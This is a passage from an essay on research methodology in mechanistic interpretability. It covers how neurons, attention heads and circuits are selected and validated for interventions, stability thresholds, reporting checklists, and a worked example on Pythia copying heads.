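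The classifier's L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, helps explain this. Suppose neurons A and B carry the same signal, but A's values are 2 per cent larger in this sample, and the classifier needs a combined signal of 1:

1.02 w_A + w_B = 1

The classifier needs a weight of 0.98 if it uses only A and 1 if it uses only B. Any mixture has a total weight in between, so using A alone gives the lowest L1 penalty. If B's values are slightly larger in the next sample, the classifier drops A and selects B. Zou and Hastie described this behaviour in 2005.

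An L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, would give A and B weights of about 0.50 and 0.49. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the classifier with an L2 penalty, its top-ranked neurons included between 0% and 25% of the original selection. This is expected if neurons are in correlated groups, because ten near-copies each get about a tenth of the weight and may all rank below a single neuron with a smaller role.

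The lists also differed between datasets. The trivia and biomedical lists had four neurons in common, and no neuron was on all three lists. But the classifier trained on trivia questions still detected false answers to biomedical questions with an AUC of 0.868.

Correlated neurons are interchangeable for prediction, but intervening on them may have different effects. Cavus and colleagues propose that future work ablate the correlated neurons that were not selected, to test whether they also affect the answers.

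### Every subset of twelve neurons

A researcher can test every combination of components if the group is small enough. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 feedforward neurons. The study responded to a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba".

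Yavuz asked three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters similar two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. The intervention copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run that asked only the first step, who the main character is. Yavuz counted a flip if the model then preferred the first token of the intermediate answer, "Simba", to the first token of the final answer, "Scar".

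| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions flipped by random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest set that flips the answer | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Flipped questions with two non-overlapping sets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The effects were nearly additive. The sum of the single-neuron effects, scaled down by about a fifth, explained 84 to 90 per cent of the variance across subsets. This helps explain why alternative sets exist. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for "Scar" by 0.5 logits. If the preference starts at 2.8 logits, any six neurons flip the answer, so the 12 can be divided into two sets that each flip it. If it starts at 3.2, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven share at least two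 neurons.

Whether a set of neurons looks unique depends partly on how confident the model was. Non-overlapping sets existed for 13 of 15 flipped questions where the model's starting preference was below 4 logits, but for only 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. The counts cover only the 12 selected neurons, so other sets may exist outside that group.

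The groups transferred well to rephrasings of the same question, with the ranking of subsets by effect hardly changing (rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98). On other two-step questions, intervening on the same neurons removed 9 to 18 per cent of the model's preference for the final answer, compared with more than 150 per cent on the original question. But some of the effect was general disruption, since copying the neurons' activations from an unrelated two-step question removed 85 to 92 per cent of the preference.

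A separate experiment shows that additivity and transfer don't establish what neurons represent. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The selected neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive and transferred to new questions. Yet replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model depended on these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

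### What one can still claim

A successful intervention shows that the tested set of components is sufficient under the conditions of the test, even if other sets can also produce the behaviour. Copying four particular neurons is enough to change "Scar" to "Simba" in Qwen3-1.7B, and this would remain true if another four also worked. A claim of sufficiency needs to state its conditions, including the prompts, the replacement values and what counts as success. The three-edge IOI circuit, for example, is sufficient only when everything else is set to zero.

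The claim that a behaviour is located in the chosen components isn't justified, because it implies that other components don't do the same job. For the hallucination neurons, the evidence supports the claims that nine neurons help predict false answers and that suppressing them slightly lowers accuracy, but not the claim that hallucination comes from those nine. Claims about a correlated group, or about a core set that recurs across searches, are easier to defend than claims about individual components.

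This matters when someone wants to remove a behaviour, because ablating a sufficient set of components may leave another route intact. A backup may take over, or the model may not use that set for other phrasings.

A more direct test of location is to exclude the chosen components and search again. Chen and colleagues did this with the three edges and found no IOI circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy. But when they split the prompts by the order of the two names and searched each half separately, both searches found small circuits that worked well without any of the three edges.

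## What a study should report about how its targets were chosen

Readers can judge a result about a selected component only if they know how the researchers selected it. A study that intervenes on chosen components should therefore report ten things:

1. The candidate pool and its size, including any filter applied before scoring. The highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, and more so in a larger pool.
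2. The selection rule, its cut-off and the reason for the cut-off. Researchers who adjust a cut-off after seeing results can end up with whichever list looks best.
3. The prompts used to choose and to test, with the number of each and any names, templates or questions they share. Measuring an effect on the selection prompts overstates it.
4. The estimator, the output measure, the corrupted prompts or replacement values, and the token position of the intervention. Each of these can change which components rank highest.
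5. Everything tried and dropped, such as other layers, strengths, measures and selection rules. The best of 24 analyses will often look significant by chance.
6. The check for missed components, for instance a bound from patching random subsets. Gradient estimates can rank an important component too low for anyone to test it.
7. The effect size on held-out prompts, with an interval and the unit of resampling. A significant effect can be tiny, and 200 prompts from five templates are not 200 independent observations.
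8. The controls and how the researchers chose them. A component that matters for everything will also matter for the task in question.
9. The stability of the selection when the prompts or settings change. A single search can't show whether another list would have done as well.
10. The strongest claim the design supports. Readers may otherwise take a set that is sufficient for a behaviour to be the only such set.

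Some of these choices are easy to make without noticing. An SAE feature is active at many tokens, and the effect of ablating it depends on the token. Researchers usually measure the effect where the feature is most active, but that token depends on the SAE, as Noël (2026) shows in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*. Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting weights, varying one training choice at a time, so that each feature had a counterpart in the others. Only 13.9 per cent of features were most active at the same token in two SAEs, compared with 3.5 per cent expected by chance.

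Among the 93 of 240 features that were active in all six SAEs at common tokens, disagreement between the SAEs about individual features accounted for 7.6 per cent of the variance in measured effects when each SAE used its own tokens. It was undetectable when all six used the same tokens. Over the full sample the disagreement was 18.4 per cent, so much of it may come from features that can't be compared at common tokens. Noël also checked five published papers that ablate single features, and none reported the token position.

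### Proposed thresholds

Méloux and colleagues suggest a minimum standard for calling a circuit stable. Researchers would repeat the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, and the mean Jaccard index between the resulting circuits should be above 0.8, a threshold Méloux and colleagues call tentative. They also recommend reporting how much the circuit's error varies and repeating the search with different settings and strengths of corruption.

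Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for neurons chosen by a sparse classifier. The table sets the two proposals side by side.

| Check | Result that raises doubt | Basis for the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits from 100 or more bootstrap samples (Méloux and colleagues) | Mean Jaccard index of 0.8 or less | Convention |
| Neurons from five or more bootstrap samples (Cavus and colleagues) | Mean Jaccard index below 0.7 | Convention |
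| Correlation with neurons outside the list (Cavus and colleagues) | More than about 30% of the chosen neurons have a partner correlated above 0.7 | Convention |
| Agreement between classifiers with L1 and L2 penalties (Cavus and colleagues) | Overlap below 50% | Convention |
| Suppressing the neurons, with random neurons from the same layers for comparison (Cavus and colleagues) | No significant change in accuracy, or a similar change with random neurons | The test has a derivation, but the 5% level is a convention |
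| Overlap between datasets or models (Cavus and colleagues) | Mean Jaccard index "at or near zero" | No exact cut-off |

There are good reasons to run these checks. An L1 penalty, for example, is known to select almost arbitrarily among correlated neurons. But neither group shows that lists scoring above its cut-off hold up better in later tests than lists just below it. When Rai and colleagues tested circuits on variants of a task, overlap hardly predicted which circuits would transfer.

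The same cut-off is also stricter for short lists than for long ones. Two lists of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.8 share 89 per cent of their members. Two four-neuron lists that differ by one neuron score 3/5, or 0.6, so a rule that always returns four neurons can average above 0.8 only if more than half of the pairs of lists match exactly. Two 1,000-edge circuits can each contain 100 edges that the other lacks and still score 0.82.

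A correctly calculated significance test can also be too easy to pass. Cavus and colleagues compared the overlap between different datasets' neuron lists with the overlap expected from lists drawn at random from all 348,160 neurons. A ten-neuron list for trivia questions and a four-neuron list for web-search questions shared one neuron, which gave p = 0.0001. With such a large pool, even one shared neuron is highly significant. Comparing the overlap with that of random lists of similarly active neurons would be more informative.

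### Fixing the choices before the test

Eftekharizadeh assigned the questions to three sets using a hash, a fixed calculation on each question's identity. The development set was for building and revising methods, the selection set for making the remaining choices, such as the layer, and the test set for a single final analysis. Eftekharizadeh fixed the estimators, controls and decision rules before reading the test data, and reported two estimators abandoned during development.

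Eftekharizadeh allowed a method to be revised if it failed in development, but not replaced if it failed on the test set. Replacing failed methods would make it more likely that one passed by chance. If five useless estimators each had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one would pass 23 per cent of the time. Eftekharizadeh also ruled out increasing the strength of an edit until the model's text changed, because that would be another way of searching for a positive result.

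Readers usually have to trust researchers about whether they chose their targets before seeing the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites pre-registration, in which researchers publish their plan before a study, as one of psychology's responses to its replication crisis. Pre-registration would give weaker protection in interpretability, because anyone with an open model and public prompts can run the test first and write the plan afterwards, while a psychologist can't easily collect data in secret before registering. Testing on new prompts from someone outside the team would be a better safeguard.

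Researchers don't have to fix the number of prompts in advance if they use confidence intervals that remain valid however often they check the results, such as those in Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026). An ordinary 95 per cent interval is not valid if they keep checking and stop when the result looks good. With ten equally spaced checks, the chance of a false positive rises from 5 to about 19 per cent. Asiaee's intervals can also cover studies that direct more interventions towards suspected failures, by reweighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Researchers still have to state which prompts and interventions they are averaging over, and they can't switch to a more favourable output measure halfway through.

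### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an interpretability claim should not be causally stronger than its evidence. They distinguish three levels, here applied to a neuron and a model's refusals of harmful requests:

- Association: the neuron's activity predicts whether the model refuses.
- Intervention: changing the neuron's activity changes how often the model refuses on the tested prompts.
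- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt, the model would have refused if the neuron's activity had been different.

Causal theory implies that evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher level, since different causal structures can produce the same correlations.

The boundary between intervention and counterfactual is less clear for neural networks than for people. A doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, but a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a change to one neuron. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers can compute the effect of a patch exactly for a fixed prompt and corruption. But this effect doesn't show that the neuron represents a particular concept, or that no other component could produce the same result.

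Which words belong to which level is a matter of convention, and Joshi and colleagues are inconsistent about it. Their coding rules treat "the model encodes X" as a counterfactual claim, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. If a probing study used "encodes", its claim would be two levels too strong under the coding rules but would pass the checklist.

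Joshi and colleagues applied the coding rules in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, and found that the wording of 53.5 per cent could be read as stronger than the evidence. A language model made the initial annotations with human oversight. When the same model repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the figure was 41.9 per cent, which is outside the range of 47 to 54 per cent that they describe as robust. Agreement among seven language models on the strength of the claims was 0.56, below the target of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. These results suggest that overstated wording is common, but the exact rate is uncertain.

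This standard also doesn't address how researchers found the component. If they use the same 50 prompts to choose a head and to measure its effect, "ablating this head changes the output" is still an interventional claim with interventional evidence, so it meets the standard even if the reported effect is twice the true one.

### What papers report and what venues require

There appears to be no survey of how often interpretability papers report the ten items above. Apart from the studies by Noël and by Joshi and colleagues, the closest is an audit by Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*. They looked for the assumptions that link an intervention to a claimed mechanism, such as the assumption that a patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Lin and Liu report that a further 30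 papers also had no such section, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have known what sections those papers had.

No venue appears to require the full list either. Lin and Liu ask the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML to add their assumptions to submission checklists. General checklists already cover some of the items. The one completed in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) covers data splits, error bars, hyperparameters and how the hyperparameters were chosen. Under similar guidance in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), authors should state which sources of variation their error bars include. But authors could meet all these requirements without reporting the size of the candidate pool or any abandoned searches.

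Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) say in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no widely enforced standards for auditing experiments. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists established reporting practices among the field's needs.

### A worked example

Dahiya and Blondin searched four Pythia models for attention heads that copy the repeated name. Two of the models have 160 million parameters, one official and one trained separately. The other two are official models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The table applies the list to the copying heads.

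| Item | What they report | What is missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | All attention heads: 144 in each 160M model, 384 in the 410M and 128 in the 1B | Feedforward blocks were not candidates |
| Selection rule | Replacing the head must improve two measures by any amount; 21, 12, 17 and 22 heads pass | – |
| Prompts | Separate sets for screening, ranking, building the replacement values and testing | Sizes of the screening and ranking sets |
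| Estimator and settings | Exact replacement of each head's output, with the measures, test replacement values and token position | The replacement values used in the screen |
| Tried and dropped | Three alternative explanations that failed | Whether they tried other selection rules |
| Missed components | They tested every head and say the set may be incomplete | No search for heads that matter only together |
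| Held-out effects | 192 name pairs per model, with 95% intervals | Only three or four groups of templates |
| Controls | 200 matched sets of heads in each 160M model | No matched sets for the larger models |
| Stability | A different ranking found some of the same heads | No repeat of the selection on resampled prompts |
| Strongest claim | In the tested models, the chosen set worsens the preference for the right name | – |

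This account is unusually full, with enough detail to check several steps. The final lists contain exactly as many heads as passed the screen, so the ranking removed none and the screen alone determined which heads were chosen. If the two measures were unrelated, a head with no real effect would pass the screen by chance a quarter of the time, and more often if they were positively correlated. Some chosen heads may therefore have no role, but the final test used new prompts, so these chance passes don't inflate the measured effect.

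The intervals are less certain than they look. Dahiya and Blondin resampled the templates before the prompts within them, which is the right order. But the official models had only three groups of templates, so about one resample in nine will draw the same group all three times. They acknowledge the problem and also give intervals that don't resample templates. In the separately trained model, the effect on the logit difference was 0.180, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.362, so a few more templates could easily change whether the interval excludes zero.

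Each control set consisted of heads from the same layers as the chosen heads, matched to them on six properties, such as attention to each name and output size. In the official 160M model, replacing the chosen heads improved the logit difference by 1.092, while replacing the heads in each of the 200 control sets changed it by between −0.023 and 0.056. The reported p-value of 0.005 is the smallest possible with 200 controls (1/201).

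The comparison favours the chosen heads, though, because every head that passed the screen was chosen, leaving only heads that had failed it as controls. The controls show that the difference between the two groups persists on new prompts and isn't explained by the six properties, but not what would happen if the same screen were applied to a behaviour with no such heads.

In the separately trained model, the chosen heads improved the logit difference by 0.319, and the best control set improved it by 0.316. Evidently, some heads that failed the screen can help almost as much when researchers replace them together. This suggests that the screen missed some components, a possibility that testing one head at a time can't rule out.

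Some indirect evidence suggests that the selection is stable. Dahiya and Blondin separately ranked heads by how strongly they write the repeated name directly to the output. In the official 160M model, the top five are all among the 21 chosen heads. Five heads picked at random would all be in that set about once in 24,000 draws. The two methods measure related properties, so some agreement is expected, and the overlap doesn't show how much the other 16 chosen heads would change with different prompts.

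The claims mostly match the evidence. Dahiya and Blondin say they found one cause of the wrong preference, not the only one. They called the heads copying heads only after a separate test, in which they changed the name information that the heads read from the first mention of the repeated name. In the official 160M model, the original name's logit fell by 2.025 and the substituted name's rose by 2.257, as expected if the heads copy the name they read.

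The study also includes a head that lowers the repeated name's logit in the fully trained model. Dahiya and Blondin chose it because replacing it did the most damage, and they warn that selecting it this way affects the measured damage. As separate evidence, they copied the head's final parameters into the early 160M model, which closed 35 per cent of the gap in the logit difference between the early and final models.

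### Objections

The list above limits only what researchers can present as a test, which answers the objection that they need freedom to explore. Eftekharizadeh, for example, replaced an estimator that failed during development, and the final test was still valid. Lan and colleagues think it was good for the field to start without fixed rules, and they warn against standards stricter than the evidence justifies. Joshi and colleagues say their checklist isn't meant to discourage exploratory work.

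If test data is kept separate, researchers who form a new idea after the test need new prompts to check it. For IOI, a short program can generate them. For rare failures or questions written by experts, there may be no more data, and researchers may have to report the new idea as exploratory.

Another objection, that exact checks take too much compute, doesn't apply to most items on the list, which only require researchers to write down what they did. For the exact checks, Méloux and colleagues count two forward passes per edge and prompt to measure every edge. That comes to 6.5 million passes for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and 100 prompts.

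Even the stability check can take little compute. An edge's score on one prompt usually doesn't depend on the other prompts, so researchers can save the scores for each prompt and resample those instead of running the model again. For this example, the saved scores would take up about 13 megabytes. Resampling saved scores doesn't work for searches that remove edges one after another, or when the replacement values are averages over the whole dataset. If an exact check still takes too much compute, researchers can label the estimate as such and avoid claiming that untested components don't matter.

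Thresholds are also easy to game. Two random circuits that each contain 90 per cent of a model's edges have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.82, so a search could pass the 0.8 standard just by keeping nearly all edges. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Lin and Liu accept that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and say reviewers should look for real assumptions and for results that would count against those assumptions.

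Reporting the measured values reduces the incentive to aim for a cut-off. The biomedical neurons that Cavus and colleagues found had a mean Jaccard index of 0.69 over five bootstrap samples, just under their minimum of 0.7. A few more samples could easily have moved it above 0.7. Lan and colleagues point to a precedent from biology, the 2001 MIAME standard, which sets out the minimum information researchers should report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and reproduce it.
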